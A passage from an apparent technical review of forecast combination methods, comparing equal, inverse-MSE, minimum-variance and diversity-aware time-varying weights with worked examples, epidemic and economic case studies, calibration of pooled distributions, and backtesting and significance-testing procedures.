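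To reduce the RMSE from 2.235 to 1.337, the combined forecast must differ from the plain mean by at least 0.90 in root-mean-square terms, and in the right direction nearly every month. Five models with this spread allow a difference of at most 1.14, and only if one model always stands apart from four identical ones and gets all the weight. If the forecasts were spread like draws from a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew each outcome and picked the extreme forecast on the correct side would differ from the mean by about 0.81. The RMSE would then be at least 1.43, which is worse than DTVW's. If the reported RMSEs refer to the means of the forecast distributions, as this calculation assumes, DTVW came close to what perfect hindsight could achieve with these five models.

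Real gains of this size would also be unusual compared with other work. Equal weights are usually hard to beat. One explanation, cited by Aastveit and colleagues, is that optimised weights can gain little when most of the outcome is unpredictable. The oil price a month ahead is mostly unpredictable, since the best of the five models beat the no-change forecast by only 4%.

Billio and colleagues also used TVW with learning to combine two forecasts of the S&P 500 six months ahead, one from a survey of economists and one that assumed purely random returns. Over 39 forecasts, the combination had an RMSE of 11.54, which was better than the random-returns model at 12.62 but worse than the survey at 11.23. If the weights had been set using the outcome, the combination would probably have beaten both. Its log score was the best of the three, at −3.88 against −3.98 for the random-returns model and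 −20.44 for the survey, whose distributions were far too narrow. These results are believable for a forecast made without knowing the outcome, and they suggest that TVW can be useful, though without the large gains reported for oil, inflation and GDP growth.

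## When spreading weight helps and when it hurts

How far to spread weight depends mainly on how much less accurate the weaker models are and how strongly their errors correlate with the best model's. For two models, simple algebra gives the point at which sharing the weight stops improving the forecast.

### Break-even points for two models

Suppose the better of two unbiased models has an MSE of 1. The other model's error standard deviation is r times as large, and the errors of the two models have a correlation of ρ. With equal weights, the combined forecast has

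MSE_c = (1 + r² + 2ρr) / 4

Equal weights beat the better model only if r² + 2ρr is below 3. Inverse-MSE weights give the worse model a smaller share, so they can beat the better model even when the gap in accuracy is larger, as long as 2ρr³ is below 1 + r². The best non-negative weights beat the better model whenever r is below 1/ρ, and give the worse model zero weight beyond that point.

The table shows how large r can be before the better model alone does at least as well.

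| Error correlation | Equal weights | Inverse-MSE weights | Best non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

When two models' errors are uncorrelated, weighting them equally beats using the better model alone, even if the worse model's MSE is almost three times as high. With a correlation of 0.9, equal weights stop helping once the worse model's MSE is 11% higher. There is also little to gain at that correlation, because averaging two equally accurate models lowers the MSE by only 5%.

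A high correlation also makes the better model easier to identify, because errors that both models share don't affect the comparison between them. Suppose r is 1.2 and the errors are normal. After 20 outcomes, the better model has the lower MSE about 96% of the time if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 79% of the time if it is zero. With zero correlation, even picking the right model gives an expected MSE of 1, compared with 0.61 for equal weights. Winner-take-most weights are therefore least likely to favor the wrong model when the correlation is high, which is also when concentrating the weight is the right decision.

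### When the outsider is a poor model

In the example with near-copies A and B, equal weights did well because C was only moderately less accurate. Suppose C's MSE rises from 1.5 to 4.0 while its error correlation with A and B stays at 0.2.

| Weights | MSE if C's own MSE is 1.5 | MSE if C's own MSE is 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A and B, half each | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Equal | 0.709 | 1.056 |
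| Inverse MSE | 0.734 | 0.899 |
| Best possible | 0.707 | 0.896 |

Equal weights are now worse than using A alone. They raise the disagreement term to 0.944, but the average MSE rises by more, to 2.0. The two options break even when C's MSE is about 3.6.

The poor model, C, is still worth keeping. Its best weight is 0.138, and dropping it would raise the MSE from 0.896 to 0.975. Inverse-MSE weighting gives it 0.111, which is close to the best weight. The rule still treats A and B as independent, but this now lowers C's weight by less than 3 percentage points, compared with 12 in the original example. A rule that ignores correlations can therefore be good enough when the skill gap is large.

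### The forecast combination puzzle

The best weights in these examples come from the true MSEs and correlations. Forecasters have to estimate these values, and equal weights then often beat weights that are better in theory. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* quotes their description of it as the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" in practice.

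Elliott compared estimated weights with equal weights using GDP forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. He formed every group of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, which gave 9,015 groups. For each group, he estimated minimum-variance weights on the first two thirds of the record and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights necessarily beat equal weights on the first two thirds, because he had fitted them to that data. On the last third, equal weights won in 64% of the groups. The reversal is clear, even though the groups share forecasters and quarters and so are far from 9,015 independent tests.

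The most common explanation is estimation error, which Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis put forward in 2009. Gerda Claeskens and co-authors made the related point in 2016 that the usual formula for the combined MSE treats the weights as fixed, so it does not hold when the weights are noisy estimates. Elliott adds that this can only be part of the explanation, because estimation error outweighs the gain from better weights only if that gain is small.

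The gain over equal weights is often small because forecasters who survive in a panel tend to be about equally good. Elliott found that paired GDP forecasters mostly had similar error variances, probably because poor forecasters leave the survey or users ignore them. Panel members' errors also share the shocks that nobody foresaw. When accuracy and correlations are similar across the panel, the best weights are close to equal.

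### How long a record the weights need

With K models and T past outcomes, Elliott puts the cost of estimating minimum-variance weights at roughly (K − 1)/T of the MSE. If the errors are normal, unbiased and independent over time, the exact figure is

cost = (K − 1) / (T − K)

In one of his simulations, four models had error correlations that made equal weights the best choice. Weights estimated from 40 outcomes gave an MSE about 7.5% higher than equal weights did, close to the 3/40 that the rough formula predicts.

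Let g be the proportion by which the MSE of equal weights exceeds the lowest possible MSE. Estimated weights pay off on average once the cost falls below g, which happens when

T > K + (K − 1)/g

For three models, the break-even record varies enormously:

| Three models | g | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C as in the original example | 0.3% | About 600 |
| The same, but C's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the others | 6.2% | 35 |
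| C has an MSE of 4.0 and a correlation of 0.2 | 17.8% | 14 |
| Elliott's worst case for equal weights | 11.1% | 21 |

In the original example, a forecaster with quarterly data would need 150 years of outcomes before estimated weights beat equal ones. With the poor C, three and a half years would be enough. Both figures are averages over many possible records, so estimated weights will still lose in many individual cases at the break-even length.

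Elliott's worst case is for three equally accurate models with no negative correlations and no negative best weights. It occurs when two models have uncorrelated errors and the third model's errors have an average correlation of 0.5 with theirs. The best choice is then to average the first two and ignore the third. If the first two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the maximum loss from equal weights falls below 5%, and the break-even record rises to about 45 outcomes. With four models, the maximum loss in the worst case is 25%.

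The error from estimating the weights grows quickly with the number of models. With 40 outcomes, estimation adds 5% to the MSE for three models, 30% for ten and 95% for twenty. Forbidding negative weights or shrinking the weights towards equality reduces this error, so such weights can be worthwhile with fewer outcomes than the table indicates.

### Long lists of models

A long list of distinct models favours equal weights for another reason. Elliott considers models that share one common error and each have their own errors, which are not strongly related. As the list grows, equal weights average out the models' own errors and leave only the common error. No weights that sum to one can remove the common error, so the best weights end up with the same MSE as equal weights.

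This result doesn't hold when some of the models are near-copies. Suppose ten models each have an MSE of 1. Four have unrelated errors, and the other six are copies of one another, with errors that have a correlation of 0.25 with those of each of the four. Equal weights give the copies 60% of the weight and produce an MSE of 0.52, while averaging just the four produces 0.25. In Elliott's calculations, the possible loss from equal weights in this case is 108%. But a forecaster who recognises the copies can avoid most of this loss without estimating weights. Counting the copies as one model and giving each of the five distinct models a fifth of the weight reduces the MSE to 0.28.

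Elliott proposes a compromise for when the forecaster doesn't know the groups beforehand. The forecaster calculates the past MSE of the plain average for every subset of at least two models, then uses the subset with the lowest MSE. Four models have only 11 such subsets. The forecaster can thus drop a poor or redundant model without estimating exact weights.

In Elliott's simulations with 40 outcomes, the best-subset average matched estimated weights when equal weights were ideal and beat them by 1% to 4% in the other three designs. On the GDP forecasts, it beat estimated weights in 64.5% of the groups and equal weights in 47%. It was the best of the three methods in 27% of the groups and the worst in 12%, while estimated weights were the worst in 59% and equal weights in 29%. The best-subset average therefore appeals mainly to a forecaster who wants to avoid a bad result.

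### When the ranking changes

All these calculations assume that the models' accuracy and correlations stay the same. Elliott notes that others have explained the puzzle by sudden shifts in the economy or gradual changes in the relations between forecasts, both of which make past errors a worse guide to future ones.

A simple example shows how stable the models' relative accuracy must be for unequal weights to help. Two models have unrelated errors and MSEs of 1 and 2. The best weights are two thirds and one third, which give an MSE of 0.667, compared with 0.75 for equal weights. If the models swap MSEs after the forecaster has set the weights, the unequal weights give an MSE of 1.0, while equal weights still give 0.75. The unequal weights are therefore better on average only if the swap happens less than a quarter of the time. Giving all the weight to the model that was more accurate before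 would give an MSE of 1 without a swap and 2 with one, both worse than equal weights.

Even in a stable world, weights fitted on a short record are unstable. Higgins, Du and Smith (2018), in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, studied this with a simple chaotic equation and four imperfect models of it. They generated 512 separate records of 40 outcomes each and 512 of 2,048, and fitted the weights on each record. The weights barely changed between the longer records but varied widely between the shorter ones, where models that contained useful information often got a weight of zero. Seasonal climate forecasters typically have fewer than 40 years of data to learn from.

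On the short records, the combined forecast usually beat the model that appeared to be the best. Its advantage was larger when the model or settings that looked best on the short record were not actually the best. The advantage shrank when Higgins and colleagues compared the combined forecast with a single model chosen and tuned on the long records, and at longer lead times the single model sometimes did better. Spreading weight partly protects against choosing the wrong model, so it helps less when the forecaster already knows which model is right.

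### COVID-19 forecasts: size, diversity and selection

Epidemics provide some of the best field evidence, because many teams forecast the same numbers every week. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) analysed forecasts that independent teams submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts were for weekly cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, on 52 forecast dates from March 2021 to March 2022.

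They formed every group of models that had enough forecasts in common and took the median of each group's forecasts. A median is not a weighted average, but it treats every model equally, and means gave very similar results. They then compared each group with the median of all the available models, using a score that rewards forecast intervals for being accurate and narrow.

Larger groups did better on average, but most of the gain came between two and four models. This is what the algebra predicts for models of similar quality. If K models each have an MSE of 1 and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, equal weights give

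MSE_c = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

Whatever the correlation, four models achieve 75% of the reduction that an unlimited number would bring, six 83% and ten 90%. The choice of models also mattered less in larger groups.

Groups that mixed mechanistic and statistical models did about as well as groups of a single type, and a direct measure of diversity, the distance between forecasts, showed no clear relationship with accuracy. Becker and colleagues contrast this with the ambiguity decomposition, but the two are consistent, since forecasts may be far apart because some of the models are worse.

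Selecting models by their recent record did not help consistently. At each date, Becker and colleagues chose the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models of the previous four weeks and combined them with either equal weights or weights inversely proportional to their scores. Averaged over the countries, the selected groups scored about the same as the full set. They did somewhat worse for deaths and clearly better only for cases in Poland. Some small groups beat the full set over the whole year, but four weeks of scores were not enough to identify them in advance.

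Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median. This advice has limits, because their pool contained no near-copies and no model that was clearly poor throughout. Equal weights lose the most in the examples above when a pool does contain such models, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out a benefit from selection there. The earlier COVID-19 studies they cite had mixed results. A study of Germany and Poland found no systematic benefit from weighting, while in a US study trained weights improved forecasts of deaths but not of cases.

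### Influenza: several seasons to learn from

Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters can train weights on past seasons. Ray and Reich (2018), in *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, combined three models that predicted the start, peak week and peak level of the US influenza season. They trained the weights on 14 seasons and tested them on the next five, nationally and in ten regions. One of the models used only the pattern of earlier seasons, and it did much worse than the other two.

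Constant trained weights had the highest average log score, but they only narrowly beat equal weights, which gave a third of the total to the weak model. Their score was not significantly different from that of either of the two better models used alone. Combining forecasts improved consistency more clearly, with fewer very bad results relative to the other methods in the same season and region.

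Ray and Reich also let the weights change with the week of the season and with how uncertain the models were. Without a penalty on extreme or rapidly changing weights, the forecasts were worse than with constant weights. When the weights depended only on the week and a penalty kept them smooth, the forecasts were about as good as with constant weights, so even 14 seasons of data did not support much flexibility.

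The strongest result for trained weights comes from the following year. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, used stacking to combine 21 models from four research teams. They trained the weights on seven seasons, chose one of five weighting schemes before the 2017/18 season began, and then submitted forecasts weekly in real time. They scored forecasts by the typical probability given to a narrow range around the outcome, so higher scores are better.

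The stacked forecast scored 0.337 and beat all 21 of its members. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took an unweighted average of 28 models, which scored 0.321. The stacked forecast's result is more convincing because the season was one of the most severe in 15 years, while its weights came from milder winters. More than two thirds of the CDC's models were not in the stacked forecast, so the weights alone may not explain the difference between the two scores. But Reich and colleagues also report that the trained weights beat equal weights on the same 21 models.

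The chosen scheme used one set of weights for forecasts a few weeks ahead and another for the start and peak of the season. It scored 0.406 in cross-validation on the training seasons, better than the 0.400 scored by both a single set of weights and a scheme with separate weights for each of the 77 combinations of region and quantity.

The weights also show why a model's own record is a poor guide to its value in a group. The most accurate single model was itself a combination of other models on the list. Stacking gave it zero weight because the group could already reproduce its forecasts, while weighting by performance alone would have given it the largest share. Giving most of the weight to the top performer was also unattractive because the record was too unstable, with ten models beating the long-run leader in at least one season.

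### Zika: weights that arrived too late

Forecasters facing a new disease have no past seasons to learn from. In *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease*, Oidtman, Omodei and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what forecasters could have done during the 2015–16 Zika epidemic in Colombia. Their 16 models covered every combination of four assumptions about how people travel, two about how climate affects transmission and two about how often the virus entered the country. They updated the models every four weeks and calculated weights that maximised the log score of the combined forecast.

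Oidtman and colleagues found that equal weights had an RMSE of 0.640, compared with 0.705 for optimised weights. The optimised weights kept changing with the phase of the epidemic. Models that included travel between regions had most of the weight at the beginning and end, while models that treated each region separately had most of it around the peak. Twelve weeks after the first reported case, a single model had 80% of the weight. By the time a model had fitted the data well enough to gain weight, the epidemic was often entering a phase that suited a different model.

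Early in the epidemic, some models that included travel scored up to 1% better than equal weights, and in several regions on the Caribbean coast they were about 10% better at predicting the peak week. Equal weights still beat every individual model on average. To choose the right exception, a forecaster would have had to know beforehand that travel would matter most at the start. That is knowledge about the disease rather than about past scores, and a forecaster who has it can reasonably use it.

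### Learning weights from simulated outbreaks

If estimation error explains the puzzle, trained weights should do better when training data are plentiful. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Murph, Beesley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating a large library of outbreaks. Its method, epiFFORMA, adapts FFORMA, the M4 method that learns weights from features of each series. epiFFORMA uses the simulations to learn which of nine simple models do well at each stage of an outbreak, then applies this to real diseases without needing their history.

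Murph and colleagues tested their method on 11 data sets, including COVID-19, measles, dengue and polio. On average, its mean absolute error was 12% lower than that of equal weights, and its RMSE was 6% lower. Equal weights did better only for mumps and, on RMSE, for chikungunya. About 40% of the time, the method's weights were close to equal. They therefore suggest addressing the puzzle by learning when unequal weights are worth using, instead of always using them.

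The equal-weights benchmark was easier to beat here than in the COVID-19 study. The nine models include some that suit only certain phases, such as one that repeats the last value and one that assumes the long-run average. Such models can be very wrong, so there is more to gain from reducing their weight. The results also depend on how closely the simulations resemble real outbreaks. Murph and colleagues tested only diseases that spread mainly through the air or mosquitoes.

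### Screening models instead of fine-tuning their weights

Kang and colleagues' results showed that equal weights lost clearly in the M4 competition, but beating them may not have required precise weights. In *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) took the nine methods in the competition's best combination and removed those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors. A simple, robust combination of the rest did almost as well as the original and was easier to implement.

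This fits the examples above, in which most of the loss from equal weights comes from a poor model or a group of near-copies. Removing those models takes only rough estimates of each model's accuracy and correlations. Dividing the weight precisely among the remaining models takes far more data and gains little. But screening can also remove a useful model. The poor version of C would fail most accuracy screens, yet giving it a weight of 0.138 lowers the MSE by 8% compared with leaving it out.

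### When the best single model wins

A single model can perform best even in a panel of similar forecasters. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* compares six people in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters who predicted unemployment in at least 70 of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, and scores forecasts from 2006 onward.

| Forecast of US unemployment | MSE |
|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 0.1557 |
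| Equal weights | 0.1563 |
| Estimated minimum-variance weights | 0.1613 |
| Other five forecasters | 0.1681 to 0.3679 |

The best forecaster beat equal weights by 0.4%, but no one could have identified that person beforehand. Choosing any of the others would have given results between 8% and 135% worse than equal weights.

Relying on a single model makes more sense when its lead is large and lasting and the other models share most of its errors. One model's lead from 1985 to 2007 in Geweke and Amisano's study of the US economy comes close to this, but BMA still favored a different model because of older data. A forecaster who wants to concentrate the weight should therefore check that the lead is recent as well as large.

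### Choosing how far to spread the weight

The table combines the break-even calculations with the field results. The skill gap is the ratio r of a weaker model's RMSE to the best model's. The record lengths are rough and assume independent errors. If large misses tend to follow large misses, a record of the same length contains less information.

| Length of record | Skill gap | Error correlation | Stability | Number of models | Choice |
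|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 outcomes | Small or unknown | Similar for all pairs, or unknown | Any | Four to six are enough | Equal weights |
| Under 20 outcomes | Small or unknown | Some models are known near-copies | Any | Any | Diversity-aware: equal weights for each group of similar models |
| 20 to 100 outcomes | Some models are clearly poor | Low or moderate | Ranking mostly persists | Few compared with the record | Diversity-aware: non-negative weights, shrunk towards equality |
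| Several hundred outcomes, or many comparable series | Any | Differs between pairs | Relations between models persist | Can be large | Diversity-aware: stacking or minimum-variance weights |
| Long enough to rule out luck | Above 1/ρ for every rival | High for all pairs | The same model keeps its lead | Any | Winner-take-most |
| Any | The leader keeps changing | Any | Poor | Any | Equal weights, after removing models that are always poor |

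## How to test a weighting scheme before relying on it

A scheme that looks right for a panel of models can still forecast less accurately than equal weights. You can test this on past data by setting the weights at each date using only the information available then, making the combined forecast, and then comparing it with the outcome.

### The procedure

1. Choose the score, the forecast horizon, the rival schemes and the version of the data that will count as the outcome. Write these down before seeing any results.
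2. Split the record into an earlier and a later period. Use the earlier one to choose settings such as the discount factor or the strength of the diversity term, then freeze them.
3. Go through the later period one date at a time. At each date, calculate the weights from the data as they stood then, and store the combined forecast.
4. When the outcome arrives, score the stored forecast, and only then update the weights.
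5. Score the rival schemes on exactly the same dates.

The weights can keep changing in the later period, as they would in real use, but the settings must stay fixed. The order in step 4 matters because if an outcome enters the weights too early, it is used to forecast itself. The printed DTVW algorithm has this problem. A similar mistake is easy to make at long horizons. Someone forecasting four quarters ahead in early 2026 does not yet know how the forecasts made in the last three quarters of 2025 turned out, so the errors of those forecasts cannot enter the weights.

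Using data "as they stood" means using the figures available at the time, before later revisions. US statisticians first put GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022 at −1.4%, then revised it to −1.5% and later to −1.6%. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database built for this purpose. It records when each event happened and when each figure for it was published.

The effect of data revisions depends on the series. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, predicted case rates in 306 US hospital regions. Final data made their models look up to 10% more accurate than they would have been at the time, and changed the ranking. Two indicators based on medical visits did equally well on final data, but one was better in real time because its early figures needed less correction. By contrast,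 Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, found little difference in accuracy between real-time and revised data for US inflation. They were forecasting the consumer price index, which statisticians barely revise.

The choice of outcome data can also affect the ranking. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* used an agreed rule of scoring against the figures published 100 days after the study ended. Corrections continued after that, and with later figures, one model that tended to predict too many admissions overtook the combined forecast for the most recent week.

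### What to compare it with

| Rival | What a win over it suggests |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Unequal weights are worth the trouble |
| Best single model so far | Combining is worth the trouble |
| Inverse-MSE weights | Relations between models matter, as well as their records |
| Stacking | The scheme adds something to scoring the combined forecast directly |
| The same scheme without its diversity term | The diversity term helps |

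The "best model so far" has to be the one with the best record at each date, since nobody could have known in advance which model would end up best. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the diversity term, because a new scheme usually differs from the other benchmarks in several ways, any of which could explain a better score.

Luo and colleagues made this comparison in their first simulation. The negative log score, where lower is better, was −0.788 for TVW, −0.807 for the adaptive version without diversity and −0.952 for DTVW, so most of the gain appeared when they added the diversity term. But they also tuned DTVW more, searching 1,681 pairs of starting values, compared with at most 41 single values for the version without diversity. In a fair comparison, both versions would get the same number of tuning attempts, on a period that does not count towards the final score.

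Running DTVW with only two models is also a simple check on the program itself. The diversity term has no effect in that case, so the versions with and without it should perform equally well, apart from random variation between runs of the particle filter. A larger difference would suggest that the tuning or a bug is responsible.

### Adding a copy

A good scheme should not change its forecast much when someone submits the same model twice. You can check this by adding an exact copy of one model, recalculating the weights and seeing how far the combined forecast moves, then doing the same for each of the other models.

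The table does this for near-copies A and B, which forecast 2.0 and 2.1, and the outsider C, which forecasts 4.0. The DTVW row uses the starting values from the oil study and assumes that the models were equally accurate in the past, so the weights differ only because of the diversity term.

| Weights | Original forecast | With a copy of A | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.70 | 2.53 | 3.03 |
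| Inverse MSE | 2.54 | 2.39 | 2.83 |
| DTVW, diversity term only | 2.76 | 2.59 | 3.02 |
| Climate formula (σ_D = 1, σ_S = 0.7) | 2.73 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Minimum variance | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

Equal weights fail this check, and the DTVW term does hardly any better. It measures distance from the average forecast, and a second copy of C pulls that average towards C. Past outcomes could correct some of this in a real run. The climate formula passes because it counts similar models. Minimum-variance weights also pass, but an exact copy means the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the software must handle many equally good ways of dividing the weight.

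Repeating the check with a little random noise added to the copy can catch a program that only deletes identical forecasts. Such a program would pass the exact version but still count near-copies twice. Passing is not enough on its own, because a scheme that always gives one model all the weight also passes.

### Replacing the diversity signal with random numbers

Adding a diversity term can improve a weighting scheme's score even if the diversity values contain no useful information, because the term gives the forecaster another setting to tune and may keep the weights from concentrating on one model. One way to check is to replace the diversity values with random numbers. If the score improves by the same amount, diversity did not cause the gain.

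McDonald and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their COVID-19 indicators. They suspected that adding any variable might stabilise their model, so they replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history. The fake indicators gave essentially no improvement, which suggests the real ones carried useful information.

Random values used to test a diversity term should resemble the real ones. The same model often stands apart for months, and drawing new random numbers at every date would lose that pattern. A fixed random relabelling of the models can preserve it, for example by always giving model 1 the diversity value of model 4. Five models allow 119 relabellings. If the term is useless, the real labels have about a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random relabellings. Each relabelled run needs the same tuning as the original.

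### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The effective number is K when K models have equal weights, and 1 when a single model has all the weight.

This number is most useful when plotted over time. If it falls towards 1 after a few dozen outcomes, the scheme has put most of the weight on one forecast, perhaps because of luck. Repeated jumps between 4 and 1 suggest that the weights are following noise. If it stays close to K, the scheme is nearly the same as equal weights. In the DTVW oil study, the diversity term alone could not bring it below about 4.97 out of 5.

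The effective number ignores similarity between models. Equal weights on A, B and C give 3, but merging the two near-copies leaves weights of two thirds and one third, and an effective number of 1.8. Negative weights can push it below 1. The weights of 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4 from the earlier example give 0.36, which indicates that the forecast depends on large weights offsetting each other. Particle filters use a similar formula to calculate an "effective sample size", but this counts particles and doesn't measure how weight is spread across models.

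### Why spreading weight widens probability forecasts

Changing the weights on probability forecasts changes the width of the combined distribution as well as its centre. The variance of a linear pool is

Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ_c)²

where μ_i and σ_i² are model i's mean and variance, and μ_c is the pool's mean. The first part is the average variance, and the second is the disagreement between the means. Two forecasts with means of −1 and 1 and variances of 1 have an equally weighted pool with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the variance is only 1.36. A scheme that moves weight towards an outlier can therefore widen the forecast even if none of the models has become less certain.

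The extra width is often a mistake. In the ambiguity decomposition, disagreement is subtracted from the models' average squared error, but here it is added to their average variance. If each model's variance matches its own MSE, the pool's variance exceeds its MSE by twice the disagreement term, on average. The pool therefore overstates its uncertainty more when diversity does more to reduce error. For A and C with equal weights, the average variance is 1.25 and the disagreement term is 0.50, so the pool has a variance of 1.75 and an MSE of only 0.75. For the near-copies A and B, the pool has a variance of 1.025 and an MSE of 0.975.

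Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves more generally that a pool of distinct calibrated forecasts is too wide. The proof uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability a forecast gave to values up to and including the outcome. A forecast is calibrated if its PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that, for instance, a tenth of outcomes fall below its 10% point. Evenly spread values have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The pool's PIT is the weighted average of the models' PITs, and averaging values that differ reduces their variance, so the pool has too many PIT values near the middle.

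In a histogram of the PIT values, a hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased.

Gneiting and Ranjan also simulated three calibrated forecasters, each with some shared and some private information. They fitted the combinations on 500 cases and tested them on another 500.

| Forecast | PIT variance (ideal 0.083) | Typical standard deviation | Log score |
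|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | −1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The plain pool beat the best forecaster even though its distribution was too wide, and both corrected pools beat the plain pool. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the width of every member's distribution by a constant, here 0.78, before pooling. The beta-transformed pool combines the members' distributions unchanged, then adjusts the pooled cumulative probabilities with a two-parameter curve.

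Both corrections are forms of recalibration. A correction fitted once can become outdated as the weights change, so Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, update theirs after each outcome. On exchange rates and US inflation, this generally spread the PIT values more evenly, but it improved accuracy mainly where the original forecasts were badly calibrated. They also show that a poorly fitting correction can make the log score worse.

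### Averaging quantiles instead

Another remedy is to average the forecasts' quantiles. The combined 10% point is the average of the models' 10% points, and likewise at every other level. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two normal forecasts, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean, but it has two peaks and a standard deviation of 12.7.

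The quantile average is never wider than the pool, but it can still be miscalibrated. For A and C with normal forecasts, its variance is 1.24. This is closer to the MSE of 0.75 than the pool's variance of 1.75, but still too high. If the models are overconfident, the quantile average can be too narrow, and the pool's extra width helps. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the quantile average and the pool.

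No single way of combining forecasts is always best, as epidemic forecasts show. According to Shandross and colleagues, linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts, but a trimmed linear pool did best for longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) also found in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* that models of COVID-19 deaths often gave narrow but inaccurate ranges.

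Before comparing weighting schemes on a density score, a forecaster should recalibrate the forecasts from every scheme, including equal weights, in the same way. Otherwise a scheme can score best because its forecasts happen to have the right width, even if its weights are no better.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

A lower average error may still be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test, from 1995, takes the difference between two schemes' losses on each occasion and asks whether its average is distinguishable from zero:

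DM = √P × average difference / estimated standard deviation

P is the number of forecasts. The test works for both squared errors and density scores such as the CRPS. In large samples, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 40 forecasts, an average difference of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40, the statistic is 1.58, so the evidence is weak.

That calculation treats the differences as independent. Forecasts made each quarter for four quarters ahead overlap, so a single shock can affect four in a row. The standard deviation in the formula has to allow for the resulting correlation. If the differences had correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at one, two and three quarters apart, the correct standard deviation would be twice as large and the statistic only 0.79. The 40 forecasts would contain as much information as 10 independent ones.

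The original test allows for correlation up to h − 1 periods apart, where h is the horizon, but estimates it poorly from short records. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts, for which a 5% test should find a difference 5% of the time. With 75 forecasts and a horizon of 12, the original test found one 16% of the time. A common small-sample correction reduced this to 10.8%. A "fixed-smoothing" version, which allows for longer-lasting correlation and requires a larger statistic to report a difference, reduced it to 5.2%.

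The choice of test version can change the conclusion. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of current-quarter US growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79, well above its critical value of 1.96. One fixed-smoothing version gave 2.26, below its critical value of roughly 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the two conflict.

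Tests on short records also miss real differences. When Shin and Schor made one forecast truly better and adjusted every test to a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests detected the difference only 5% to 13% of the time with 75 forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, most versions detected it 61% to 81% of the time. A non-significant result from a few dozen quarters is therefore poor evidence that two schemes are equally good. The average gain and its margin of error are more informative than statistical significance alone.

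### Trying many schemes and reporting one

None of these tests protects a forecaster who tries many schemes and reports only the best. Suppose 20 schemes are exactly as good as equal weights, and luck moves each one's measured gain by about 2 percentage points. If their results are independent, the best will show an average gain of about 3.7 percentage points, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% test. Variants of one scheme tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers these figures but does not remove the problem.

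Each combination of discount factor, starting values, score and test period that a forecaster tries counts as a separate attempt. The safest approach is to choose one scheme in the tuning period and test only that one. A forecaster who wants to test several can report them all and divide the significance level by their number, so with 20 schemes a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each. Anyone who changes a scheme after seeing its test scores has used the test period for tuning and needs new outcomes to test the revised version.
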